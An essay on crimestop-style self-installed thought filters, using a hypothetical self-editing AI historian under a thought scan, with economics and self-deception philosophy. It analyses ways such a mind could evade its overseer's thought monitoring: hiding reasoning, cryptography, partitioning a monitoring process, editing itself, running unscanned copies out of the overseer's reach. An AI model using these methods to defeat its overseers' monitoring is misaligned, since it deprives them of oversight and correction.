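# Self-installed thought filters: crimestop in minds that can edit themselves

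## Orwell's crimestop and the scanned digital mind

A self-installed thought filter is a lasting change that a mind makes to itself so that certain kinds of thoughts never start. Orwell (1949) described the human version, which he called crimestop, in *1984*, his novel about a totalitarian state. The digital version would need a mind that runs on a computer, that others can inspect while it thinks, and that can rewrite parts of itself. As far as anyone knows, no such mind exists. We can draw on philosophy, logic, experiments on people and studies of language models, but each applies only partly to such a mind.

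Suppose a software mind works as a historian in a national archive, studying a famine that killed a great many people two generations ago. The official explanation is drought. The historian has read the harvest returns and about half of the port records when it learns that someone scans its reasoning as it works, and that one conclusion is forbidden: that the government of the day caused the famine by exporting grain. It also learns that it can directly edit its own memories, habits of thought and motives, which a human historian could change only through learning, practice or the passing of time.

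The historian is a self-editing mind. The inspection is a thought scan, which covers what a mind is thinking, not what it says or does. The overseer is whoever runs the scans and attaches penalties to the results. A flag is the scan's report, right or wrong, that a forbidden thought has occurred. In this case, the overseer lets the historian read and remember the ban, so merely having the sentence in mind is no offence. Reasoning towards the conclusion, or accepting it, brings a flag. The historian loses access to the archive after one flag and would be destroyed after several.

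The historian has not yet drawn the conclusion, but it can see that the remaining port records might lead it to do so. It could leave them unopened. That would be deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use available information. But the historian would have to keep making that choice, and the harvest returns it already knows might be enough for it to draw the conclusion anyway. Or it could edit itself once so that it never starts that line of reasoning.

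### Crimestop in the novel

The novel explains crimestop through a forbidden book attributed to the dissident Emmanuel Goldstein, which the hero, Winston Smith, reads shortly before his arrest. According to the book, the Thought Police watch members of the ruling Party from birth to death. They cannot read thoughts directly, so they infer them from signs such as a facial expression, a nervous habit or words muttered in sleep. No law in the state of Oceania formally forbids anything, and the Party leaves many required beliefs unstated because stating them would expose the contradictions in its doctrine, Ingsoc. Members therefore need the right instincts as well as the right opinions, and they acquire those instincts through childhood training.

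Crimestop is the first and simplest stage of that training. Goldstein calls it "protective stupidity" and describes it as "stopping short, as though by instinct, at the threshold of any dangerous thought". He says that people who have it do not grasp analogies, fail to notice logical errors, and misunderstand the simplest arguments against Ingsoc. They are also bored or repelled by any train of thought that could lead to heresy.

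A historian with crimestop, working in an archive, would study a famine in a neighbouring country, where everybody agrees that grain exports were to blame, and see no resemblance. It would copy out two official tonnage figures that cannot both be true without noticing the contradiction. It would find a colleague's two-line argument muddled and the port records dull.

Crimestop, as Goldstein describes it, includes being bored by thoughts that could lead to heresy. Missing an analogy or an error disables reasoning that has already reached dangerous material, while boredom keeps the mind from getting near it. Since many of the thoughts that could lead to heresy are harmless in themselves, crimestop blocks much more than the forbidden belief. For example, a historian who finds port records boring because they could lead to a heretical conclusion will also miss whatever else is in them.

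Most people in Oceania do not need crimestop. The proles, perhaps 85 per cent of the population, have no standards of comparison and so never realise they are oppressed, and the Party lets them think what they like. The Party cannot keep its own members this ignorant, because they run the state. The historian is like a Party member in this respect, since it would be useless to the archive if it knew nothing about famines.

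Winston learns crimestop as a prisoner, after torture. He begins by writing what the Party wants on a slate, including that two and two make five, and surrender seems easy. Then he considers that O'Brien, his interrogator, claimed to be able to float off the floor like a soap bubble if he wished. It suddenly occurs to Winston that this would not really happen and that people would only imagine it. He pushes the thought under and refutes it almost at once, but refuting it does not satisfy him. He decides that the thought "ought never to have occurred to him", and that a properly trained mind would have had a blind spot there.

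Winston practises crimestop by setting himself propositions, for instance that the Party says the earth is flat, or that ice is heavier than water, and training himself not to see or not to understand the arguments against them. He finds it hard. He cannot work out the arithmetic that follows from two and two making five, and he has to use delicate logic at one moment and miss the crudest errors at the next. Orwell remarks that stupidity is as difficult to attain as intelligence. A practical reason is that Winston has to recognise an argument as dangerous before he can fail to understand it.

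The exercise would also be riskier under a thought scan than in a cell, because Winston must call up each dangerous argument to practise not seeing it. Police watching from outside might miss this, but a good scan would detect it and flag the historian at every repetition. A direct edit could make the practice unnecessary, which is probably the largest difference between the historian's position and Winston's.

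Winston fails to train himself in crimestop, at least through practice alone. He wakes from a reverie to hear himself crying out for Julia, his lover. When O'Brien asks about his true feelings towards Big Brother, the Party's figurehead, Winston says he hates him. O'Brien tells him that there is little wrong with him intellectually and that only his emotions have failed to improve. The novel carefully describes what a person would have to learn to practise crimestop, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of whether anyone could.

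Crimestop ends a line of thought before it produces a belief that contradicts one already held. It is easy to confuse with doublethink, which is the power to hold two contradictory beliefs at once and accept both. Doublethink includes forgetting an inconvenient fact, recalling it when needed, and forgetting that one tampered with it.

### Why anyone would scan a digital mind

An overseer might scan digital minds to stay in power, which is why the Party watches its members, but there are better reasons to do so. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) offer one among many theses that they do not yet endorse with confidence. An AI might be able to create conscious or otherwise morally significant beings inside its own mind and abuse them there, which they call mind crime. Unlike a person, an AI that imagined hurting someone in enough detail might create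 an actual victim, possibly with no outward sign. Rules that protect such victims may therefore have to cover an AI's private thoughts.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that freedom of thought, like freedom of speech and reproduction, needs adapting to AIs with superhuman capabilities in those areas. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The adaptation they have in mind is a restriction, but the comparison also suggests a limit to it, since campaign finance laws restrict speakers because of their power, whatever their opinions.

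If that reading is right, the argument does little to support the historian's overseer. Nobody inside the historian suffers when it works out where the grain went. The overseer objects to the content of a belief. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that if minds are easy to modify, governments could use coercion to instil loyalty to the existing authorities.

The line is not entirely clear, however. In a passage on privacy, they find it conceivable that an AI could violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, if it built a detailed and accurate model of that person's inner thoughts from their public behaviour. The harm in that case is an inference from public evidence, and the historian's forbidden conclusion is also an inference from evidence. An overseer could use the privacy argument more plausibly if that conclusion concerned the private life of a living official rather than a policy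 of two generations ago.

The same equipment would serve both purposes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to a private computer, report whether criminal activity is taking place, and then discard its memories of what it saw. Its source code could be open so that all parties could verify how it works. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of brain emulations, gives the police short-lived copies that study private information and report only violations of the law. Both arrangements would protect a mind's legitimate secrets, a real improvement on Oceania, but neither determines what counts as a violation. If the law made it a crime to believe something about grain exports, an inspector that forgets would report the historian in a single word, as discreetly as it would report a torturer.

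### What self-editing presupposes

The overseer needs to read a mind. The historian needs to rewrite one, and success at reading does not guarantee success at rewriting.

In Hanson's scenario, minds can be read much more extensively than they can be edited. His emulations, or ems, come from scanning a particular human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. Ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching activation states. But complex brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks (his argument about wages supposes about a thousand useful ones). An em historian would have only these general tweaks to protect a mind whose surface others could read. One of them might well dull curiosity, but it is hard to imagine one that dulls curiosity only about one country's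 grain exports in one decade.

Minds that began as software might allow more editing. Bostrom and Shulman expect that electronic interventions could directly reprogram the goals and reward systems of digital minds, and they count several uses as benefits, such as breaking an unwanted addiction or protecting a higher ideal from momentary temptation. A mind under threat could use the same tool to install a thought filter. But a mind does not understand its own workings just because it runs as software. Engineers train today's language models rather than write them line by line, and nobody can simply open one up and point to where a given habit of reasoning sits. The historian would need access to the parts of itself that carry its habits, a way to find the right ones, and a way to change them without damaging the rest of its scholarship. The running example makes the large assumption that the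 historian has all three.

Cheap copies would make a bad edit less serious. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so a historian in that world could return to an earlier state if it still wanted to. He also expects archived copies to help the law establish what an em knew and intended, and the overseer could consult them too.

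Methods for reading thoughts had visibly improved by 2026, at least for language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, into readable English. In one coding test, these readings showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested 16 per cent of the time, although it never wrote this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly use the method before a model's release, but that the readings often contain significant hallucinations. Anthropic also considers the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring. An overseer relying on readings this unreliable would sometimes flag thoughts that the historian never had, which gives the historian a reason to avoid the whole subject and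 not just the conclusion.

### Hiding, suppressing and never starting

A mind that faces a scan can hide a forbidden thought, suppress it each time it comes, or prevent it from starting, and Winston goes through all three.

For years Winston hides a heretical mind beneath an appearance of conformity. In prison he learns that the police, working from faces and habits, had watched him for seven years and had been able to infer his every train of thought. Hiding from a thought scan is harder still, because the overseer no longer depends on appearances. It may not be hopeless for a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to conceal in the digital realm. But the historian would still have to think in some form, and keep the scan from reading that form for as long as the scans go on.

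After the outburst about Julia, Winston plans to hide his hatred even from himself. He will never let it into consciousness in a form that could be named until the last seconds before he is shot, when he will release it. This is still hiding, since he keeps the hatred whole and intends to use it. The plan might even work against a scan that detects only what a mind could put into words. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes a research tool of roughly that kind, the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts a language model is poised to verbalise.

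Winston uses suppression when he doubts O'Brien's claim that he could float off the floor like a soap bubble. He recognises the thought and pushes it under. This doesn't stop the thought from returning, so he has to suppress it each time. Under a scan, the first moment of the thought may already be enough for a flag, so the historian could become very quick at suppression and still lose its access to the archive.

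The last response, which Winston concludes he needs but cannot manage, is to have a mind to which the thought would not occur. For the historian, this would mean a lasting change, after which the port records no longer set off the reasoning. Of the responses, only this one is a thought filter. A scan would find no suspicion because there would be none, and the historian would not be deceiving anyone about its present thoughts, even if one objects to how it came to have them. If the overseer asked whether it suspected the government, it could truthfully answer no. But the question itself might start the thought, and a filter that worked only until somebody asked would be of little use.

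## Why a mind would choose not to think

The archive employs the historian for its knowledge of famines, so the historian would need a good reason to stop itself from thinking through what that knowledge implies. People also practise deliberate ignorance, even when the information is free. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel define it as a conscious choice, and they edited a volume on the subject for the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, a series of research meetings in Frankfurt.

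Their definition fits a thought filter less well than it fits unopened port records, because the filter would keep working without any further choice. Barry Schwartz and other contributors to the same volume offer a better fit, defining deliberate ignorance as an intentional choice to create a short- or long-term barrier to information. A thought filter would be a long-term barrier, although it would block the historian from its own conclusions rather than from the records.

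Hertwig and Engel distinguish six functions of deliberate ignorance:

- regulating emotions and avoiding regret, as when someone at risk of Huntington's disease declines the genetic test
- keeping up suspense or surprise, as when someone avoids hearing the score of a match before watching it
- improving performance, for example by shutting out information that would distract or mislead
- judging impartially, as when an orchestra auditions players behind a screen
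- keeping the amount of information manageable
- gaining a strategic advantage, such as a stronger bargaining position, control over one's own later behaviour, or an excuse

With or without a scan, the historian might have an emotional reason to avoid its conclusion, since it may be painful to learn that one's own government starved people. The scan adds a strategic reason. Brown and Walasek argue in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice* that any model of deliberate ignorance must specify what a person gains by giving up information. In the models they review, people gain more pleasant beliefs, more consistent beliefs or better decisions. The historian would gain fewer flags, a benefit that depends entirely on what somebody else does.

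### Ignorance as a bargaining strength

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains how a negotiator can benefit from not knowing something. He starts from the more general paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will not go above $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer does this without lying, by changing his own incentives so that his claim is true.

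Ignorance can have a similar effect. Schelling imagines two parties who negotiate by letter, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. A party who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's offer cannot deter them from making their own. If the other side knows this, it also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a deadlock. If it doesn't know, the advantage is lost, just as a buyer who binds himself without telling the seller gives up his flexibility for nothing.

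A thought filter would change the historian much as the bet changes the buyer, by letting the historian truthfully promise never to draw the forbidden conclusion. Unlike the bet, the filter would be useful even if the overseer didn't know about it, because the scan would still find nothing to flag. Telling the overseer might bring further benefits, such as fewer scans.

Self-editing might also backfire. If overseers learn that minds edit themselves when threatened with flags, they have an easy way to shape minds and a reason to threaten more of them. Schelling points out that a threat cannot deter an opponent who cannot understand it. By the same logic, the historian might be safer if the overseer knew that the historian could not edit itself, since a threat would then achieve less. This would not protect it from an overseer willing to lose a few historians.

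Deliberate ignorance makes no sense in standard models, according to *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, because someone who can look at information privately can then behave as if they had not. That argument relies on privacy, which a thought scan removes. In the Strüngmann volume, Sarah Auster and Jason Dana describe a milder version of this problem, in which negotiators avoid information they might accidentally reveal. They add that knowledge can trigger a person's own moral constraints. A historian who knew that exports had caused the famine might feel obliged to tell someone, which would be more dangerous than thinking it.

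### Keeping facts from a later self

A person's opponent in a strategic situation can be their own later self. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model someone who decides whether to consume a good that affects their future welfare. This person does not know how large the effect is, but can find out for free. Their preferences are inconsistent over time, and they cannot commit to future choices, so their present and later selves are like different players in a game.

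An invented example shows why such a person might refuse free information. A woman who may smoke tomorrow gives everything after the current day half weight. Smoking would bring her pleasure worth 3 and later harm of either 4 or 10, with equal probability. Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she discounts them equally. Even the smaller harm exceeds the pleasure, so she does not want to smoke in either case.

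Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate and count in full, while the harm will still count for half. If she doesn't know how harmful the cigarette is, she will assume the average of 7, count it as 3.5, and not smoke. If she has learned that the harm is only 4, she will count it as 2 and smoke. So today she is better off not finding out.

Carrillo and Mariotti show that in some equilibria of their game, each of a person's selves stops learning once its beliefs reach certain values, although learning more would be free. All of these equilibria are better for the selves than the one in which they learn everything.

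The historian could have a similar problem. In the morning, it might judge that the answer is not worth a flag. By the afternoon, with the port records open, it might want the answer more than it fears the penalty. The person in the model has no way to commit, so she can protect herself only by staying ignorant. A self-editing mind can commit by installing a filter, which would bind its later selves whether or not they agreed. A smaller edit might be enough, one that kept it as cautious in the afternoon as in the morning and left its reasoning intact. But this edit would help only if a cautious mind could keep the thought from starting.

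People also use ignorance to escape self-discipline. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of subjects ignored free information about calories. Those at risk then ate significantly more calories. Their ignorance gave them an excuse to indulge despite the harm to their later selves. A mind that regards its thought filter as a sensible precaution might likewise be using it as an excuse, perhaps to avoid an awkward duty to speak up.

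### What people do when they can avoid knowing

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published the experiment behind most later research on excuses of this kind. As Spiekermann (2013) describes it in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, participants chose between two options, A and B, which determined how much money they and an anonymous partner would receive. A paid the chooser $6 and B paid $5. In the baseline version, the partner received $1 under A and $5 under B, so the chooser could give up one dollar to give the partner four more. Seventy-four per cent chose B.

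In another version, choosers knew what they would receive but not what their partner would. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as in the baseline or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with their partner's, only 25 per cent made the selfish choice.

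Spiekermann points out that anyone who cared only about how the money was divided would have clicked. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people's preference for fairness is illusory, and that they behave selfishly when ignorance gives them an excuse. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest, more kindly, that some of these people may believe fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know it will help.

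Later studies have broadly confirmed the result. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this experiment. About 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

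The results behind these averages vary widely. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) looked at in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. They also mention studies that found no effect, including some in Norway, and suggest that inattention may account for a sizeable share of the apparent avoidance. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What’s moral wiggle room?*, complain that nobody had specified the underlying idea as a theory, so researchers understood its core concepts differently.

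Fear of other people's disapproval is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers have observed the same avoidance under double-blind conditions, meant to keep even the experimenter from knowing who chose what. The experiments in *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas* suggest that what people want to believe about themselves also matters. Many participants looked at the consequences of an ethical decision for others only after making it, and some were willing to pay to stay ignorant.

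Whether ignorance is the default matters a great deal. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to make an active choice, and fewer still when the default was to see the information. A thought filter would never be the historian's default, because the historian would have to install it. In at least one other study, however, many people stayed ignorant even when they had to actively choose to.

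Grossman and Hua also describe a few people who avoid information about payoffs so that they will stay generous. This is rare, and small changes in the experiment often make it disappear. But it suggests that a mind under no threat might install a filter to protect a commitment it values.

These experiments are a poor basis for estimating how many self-editing minds would install thought filters. The participants avoided learning an outside fact, what their partners would receive, but they could still think about it. Nobody was reading their minds or would have punished them for looking. They also gave up one piece of information for one decision, whereas the historian would permanently give up a whole line of thought. But the historian would be trying to avoid something much worse than losing a dollar. The experiments do show that people will pass up free, relevant information for small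 gains.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested why people might be prone to hide things from themselves. People who lie may give themselves away through small signs that they know the truth. As others become better at noticing these signs, natural selection favours those who keep some facts and motives out of their own consciousness, because they don't show the signs. Winston's plan to hide his hatred of Big Brother even from himself follows the same logic.

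One objection is that people are bad at spotting lies. In laboratory studies they generally do only slightly better than chance, so an ordinary liar may gain little from self-deception. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel have replied that these studies typically involve strangers, trivial lies and no opportunity to ask questions, whereas liars in everyday life often face people who know them well and can keep questioning them.

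Self-deception also has drawbacks. People who believe their own lies will act on them, even in matters that have nothing to do with whoever they wanted to deceive. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that a mind might store the truth unconsciously and still make some use of it. But then it is harder to say in what sense the person has deceived themselves. Sceptics add that much of the evidence has simpler explanations. People may believe flattering things because it feels good, or they may just be wrong.

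A thought scan could detect lies far better than a suspicious neighbour can, so the historian would have more to gain from not knowing the truth than Trivers's liars do. The historian would also have more to lose if the scan covered any unconscious store, because it could not safely keep the truth there.

Trivers's theory does not fully explain the historian's motive, however, because the overseer punishes the thought itself, whatever the historian says or intends to say. Even a historian that had never wanted to deceive anyone would have a reason to edit itself.

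### What the filter saves and what it costs

Restraint will not protect the historian if the scan catches a thought the moment it begins, and leaving the port records unopened would only lower the risk. The remaining option is for the historian to edit itself. It can plan the edit safely only because the overseer allows it to think about the ban. Under a stricter ban, the plan itself might be flagged.

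Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on what it would prevent. Suppose the historian can measure everything it cares about in the same units. The forbidden line of thought has a 0.02 probability of proving valuable, perhaps by helping to prevent another famine, and would then be worth 500, so its expected value is 0.02 × 500 = 10. Without a filter, the historian has a 0.05 probability of receiving a flag, which would mean a loss of 400, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20. A filter that removed this risk and blocked only the forbidden line of thought would avoid an expected loss of 20 and give up an expected value of 10, so it seems worthwhile.

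A filter would probably also block some harmless thoughts that resemble the forbidden one, such as the realisation that a clerk had entered the same ship twice. If it blocks eight of these thoughts, each worth 2, the historian loses another 16. Its total loss is then 26, more than the 20 the filter saves, so the historian should not install it.

More generally, let q be the probability of a flag and c its cost, p the probability that the forbidden thought proves valuable and v its value in that case, and n the number of harmless thoughts the filter blocks, each worth h. The filter pays if

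q × c > p × v + n × h.

With the figures above, the filter's gains and losses are equal when it blocks five harmless thoughts, and a sixth makes it a net loss. The historian could easily misjudge this. It will certainly think about losing the forbidden conclusion, which is what the decision seems to be about, but it is much less likely to think about losing a handful of minor corrections to shipping tables.

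The answer also depends on the penalty. If the historian were one flag away from destruction and valued its survival at 4,000, the expected loss from doing nothing would rise from 20 to 200, and even a very crude filter would be worth having. Severe penalties therefore make minds willing to accept filters that block a great deal.

The choice also depends on whose interests the historian considers. If the 500 represents the benefit to people who might otherwise starve, a historian that cared only about itself would count it as zero. By installing the filter, it would then lose 16 and save 20, so it would install the filter, though a conscientious historian should reject it.

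This assumes the filter works every time. If it prevented only half of the flags, it would save 10 and would break even only if it blocked no harmless thoughts.

### Flags on innocent minds

A mind that would never draw the forbidden conclusion may have the same motive for a filter, because scans make mistakes. Suppose an overseer scans 1,000 minds, 20 of which have the forbidden thought, and the scan flags 90 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of the other 980. It flags 18 minds correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged minds do not have the thought.

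One of the innocent minds might be a cataloguer that sorts the port records by date and has no interest in the famine. Like the historian, it has a 0.05 probability of receiving a flag, which would mean a loss of 400. It never has the forbidden thought, so a filter against that thought would be useless, but the scan confuses some of its harmless thoughts about grain tonnage with the forbidden one. If eight of these thoughts, worth 2 each, account for all of its risk, blocking them loses 16 and avoids an expected loss of 20. The cataloguer would therefore gain from a filter, although a conscientious historian facing the same risk would not.

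The scan's errors determine what the cataloguer stops thinking about, and the ban has almost no influence. Everything the cataloguer gives up is harmless, and the overseer may never have intended to discourage any of it. Editing itself helps the cataloguer only if the errors follow a pattern, because no edit could prevent random false flags. The hallucinated readings that Bazzani and Mossing found with language models would give a mind a reason to edit itself only if some subjects produced more of them than others.

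### Pricing a thought one has not had

In its calculation, the historian assigns a value to a thought it has never had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that nobody can make such a choice rationally. He rejects the idea that people could decide when to be rational and keep whichever biases make them happier. He says we cannot make ourselves believe something by an act of will. He also argues that to choose a bias sensibly, a person would first need an accurate view of its consequences, and would then have to forget that view and forget having forgotten it. He calls choosing without knowing the consequences "willful stupidity".

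His example is a driver who is irrationally optimistic about their own skill. The driver worries less than other people and does not wear a seat belt. Whether they are better off this way depends on how likely they are to crash. But they cannot work that out without an honest estimate of their driving, which would end their optimism.

Some of this argument depends on human limitations. By assumption, a self-editing mind could change its habits of thought directly and erase its memory of doing so. But self-editing does not as easily solve the problem of knowing what the mind would lose by not thinking about something.

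People reasonably insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn down, and the historian could likewise look at other famines to estimate how useful it was to learn that exports had caused them. Yudkowsky's response to this sort of argument is that people treat a blank area on their map as though the territory were blank, so the dangers they don't know about never enter the estimate. If the true probability that the forbidden thought proves valuable were 0.2 instead of 0.02, its expected value would be 100, five times the expected loss from a flag, and nothing in the historian's calculation would alert it to the mistake.

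But a self-editing mind may be able to try the edit on a copy first, which the driver can't do. The historian could install the filter in the copy, give the copy and an unedited version the same work on other famines, and have the unedited version compare the results. If the filtered copy missed eight useful points, the historian could measure what is lost when the filter blocks harmless thoughts, instead of guessing. This seems a good answer to Yudkowsky as far as those thoughts are concerned.

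The value of the forbidden thought is harder to estimate, because somebody has to think it. The historian could send an unfiltered copy of itself to read the port records, but if the overseer scans copies too, it will flag the copy instead and may well blame the historian. If the thought has a 0.02 probability of proving valuable, the historian would need 149 independent copies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this happen at least once. Each copy would have to work for as long as the historian itself expects to, and it may not be acceptable to create 149 minds for this purpose.

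If the historian could run all these copies out of the overseer's reach, the copies would learn the truth while the original stayed ignorant and could still choose the filter. But a copy could not report its findings without giving the historian the forbidden thought, so it would have to return only a verdict on whether the conclusion was worth the risk of a flag. If the verdict were no, the historian could install the filter and forget the matter. If it were yes, the historian would know that the port records contained something important and, having already read the harvest returns, could probably guess what.

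## How a filter could recognise a thought that has not been formed

A thought filter seems to face the same difficulty Winston did when he practised crimestop. To stop a thought, something in the mind must recognise it. But recognising it seems to require having it, and by then it is too late to prevent it.

The overseer's ban makes this a little easier, because the historian may keep the forbidden sentence in mind. A filter could use that sentence to recognise the conclusion once the historian had put it into words. But the scan also flags reasoning towards the conclusion, and most of that reasoning never mentions it. Suppose the historian notices that a port shipped an unusual tonnage of grain in the second winter of the famine. Whether this points towards the forbidden conclusion depends on the harvest returns for the same months. A filter that worked this out would be doing the reasoning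 it was supposed to stop.

### Sartre's objection to the censor

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre raised this difficulty against Sigmund Freud in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). As Sartre presents Freud's theory, a censor between unconscious drives and the conscious mind works like a customs post, letting some drives through and turning others back. This seems to explain how people can lie to themselves, because the conscious mind doesn't know what the censor knows.

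Sartre considers a patient who resists psychoanalysis. As the analyst gets close to the truth, the patient refuses to speak, invents dreams or abandons the treatment. Sartre asks which part of the patient is resisting. He argues that it must be the censor, because the conscious self chose the treatment and can tell no better than the analyst how close they are, while the repressed drive is trying to express itself and so is on the analyst's side. To resist at the right moment, the censor must understand where the analyst's questions are leading and compare this with what it is hiding. It must also distinguish the drives it represses from hunger, thirst and the sexual impulses it allows. Sartre concludes that the censor must be conscious of a drive in order not to be conscious of it, so the censor is lying to itself. Spade (1996) says in his course materials, *Jean-Paul Sartre's Being and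 Nothingness*, that Freud has only moved the problem of self-deception to the censor.

Spade adds that Freud used the word "censorship" mainly for dreams and often attributed repression to the ego. So Sartre may be attacking a simplified Freud, but his question applies to whatever part of a mind does the filtering.

The weakest step in the argument is probably Sartre's claim that all knowing involves being conscious of knowing. A vending machine rejects foreign coins by their size and weight without any concept of money, and a thought filter might work in a similar way. But the machine works because coins differ in ways that are easy to measure, whereas Sartre's censor has to follow a conversation and anticipate where it will end. His objection therefore gets stronger as the sorting requires more understanding.

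### Two paradoxes of self-deception

Philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), this model leads to two paradoxes. The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. A liar knows the truth and the victim believes the opposite, so someone who is both must believe two contradictory things at once. The dynamic paradox concerns the process. A trick rarely works on someone who knows about it, and self-deceivers would know what they were trying to do. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible, but most have tried to resolve the paradoxes.

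The static paradox is only a minor problem for the historian, which only has to avoid ever reaching a conclusion about what caused the famine. Having no belief about the cause contradicts nothing. The paradox would be a bigger problem if the overseer also required the historian to sincerely believe that drought was the cause.

The dynamic paradox is more serious. If the historian knows it is avoiding the port records because they might incriminate the government, it already half suspects the government.

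### Dividing the mind

One response is to let different parts of the mind play the deceiver and the deceived. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a modest division. He observed that a person can believe a proposition and also believe its opposite without believing that both are true together, as long as the two beliefs stay apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson denied that this division puts several agents in one head, and compared the result to "a brain suffering from a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy". David Pears was sometimes willing to treat the separate part as an agent. Amélie Rorty divided the mind more sharply, into parts that can have their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

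Critics complain that philosophers introduced these divisions only to remove the paradoxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who think self-deception is intentional seem to agree that an explanation should rely only on divisions we already need to explain other behaviour. A self-editing mind could avoid this complaint by actually building the division. It could set up a separate process to monitor its reasoning, and keep the rest of itself from accessing the information that process holds.

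This would hide the truth from most of the historian's mind, but not from the overseer, because a scan of the whole mind would include the monitoring process. To judge where a remark about tonnage was leading, that process would need almost as much knowledge of famines as the historian has. It would also reach the forbidden conclusion more often than the historian had, because its function would be to check for it. The division would help only if the overseer agreed not to scan the monitoring process, or if that process could work with much less understanding.

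### Bias without an intention to deceive

The paradoxes may come from treating self-deception as a kind of lying. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that it usually requires neither contradictory beliefs nor an intention to deceive. A person can deceive someone just by causing them to believe something false, as Mele did when he mistakenly told his son that his keys were on the desk. Similarly, people's wishes can lead them to false beliefs by affecting which evidence they notice and how they interpret it.

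One of Mele's examples is Ann, who has evidence that her husband is having an affair. Because the thought is unpleasant, her attention may shift whenever the subject comes to mind, without her deciding to shift it.

Mele also describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. 161 students read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda made the reported dangers fairly modest, the difference among the women disappeared. The women may have read the article more critically or less carefully because it worried them, but Mele sees no need to suppose that they intended to deceive themselves.

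Some critics reply that this is wishful thinking and not self-deception, but the dispute makes little difference to the historian. José Luis Bermúdez raises a more relevant objection when he asks why people's wishes bias them about some things and not others. Someone may be deluded about their artistic talent but see clearly that their spouse is unfaithful. Such an irregular bias would be a poor thought filter.

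A self-editing mind might be able to make the bias more dependable, for instance by giving itself a mild distaste for port records. Its attention would then drift away as Ann's does, and no censor would need to follow the argument. This resembles the boredom that Goldstein includes in crimestop. But Ann's attention shifts only after the subject has come up, which might leave time for a flag. Mele also accepts that a belief generally becomes harder to keep as the perceived evidence against it grows, and the port records might be too convincing.

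His theory also doesn't explain how the historian could install such a filter, only how it could run. The people in his typical cases never set out to deceive themselves, whereas the historian would edit itself on purpose.

### Reacting to early cues

A filter could avoid Sartre's objection by reacting to signs that tend to precede the forbidden thought, without representing the thought itself. Freud described such signs in a passage that Spade translates. He says a patient's associations break down or stray from the subject, and the patient may have disturbing feelings on getting close to it. For the historian, the sign might be that it is comparing port tonnages with harvest returns from the same winter. A detector could look for this combination without representing anything about governments or blame.

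People may already react to things without forming a belief about what they are. In experiments by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim, some participants wrongly said that a recorded voice was not their own, yet showed bodily reactions, such as skin responses, that usually accompany recognition. Gur and Sackheim took this as evidence that the participants held two contradictory beliefs and were unaware of one of them. Mele suggests that a bodily reaction may simply have a lower threshold than a belief. If so, the participants responded to their own voices without believing, even unconsciously, that the voices were theirs.

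Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the participants' bodies may have been responding to any familiar voice. A filter that relied on a cue like this would block much more than its designer wanted.

The historian would also have to choose the cues, which means learning, without following them, which lines of thought lead to the forbidden conclusion. It could study famines in other countries where everybody agrees that exports were to blame, note how the reasoning about those famines usually begins, and build a detector for similar beginnings. This works only if the scan does not confuse those famines with the forbidden one. The detector would miss any route to the conclusion that its examples did not include. It might also stop the historian from thinking about the other famines, unless the historian could restrict it to one country and decade.

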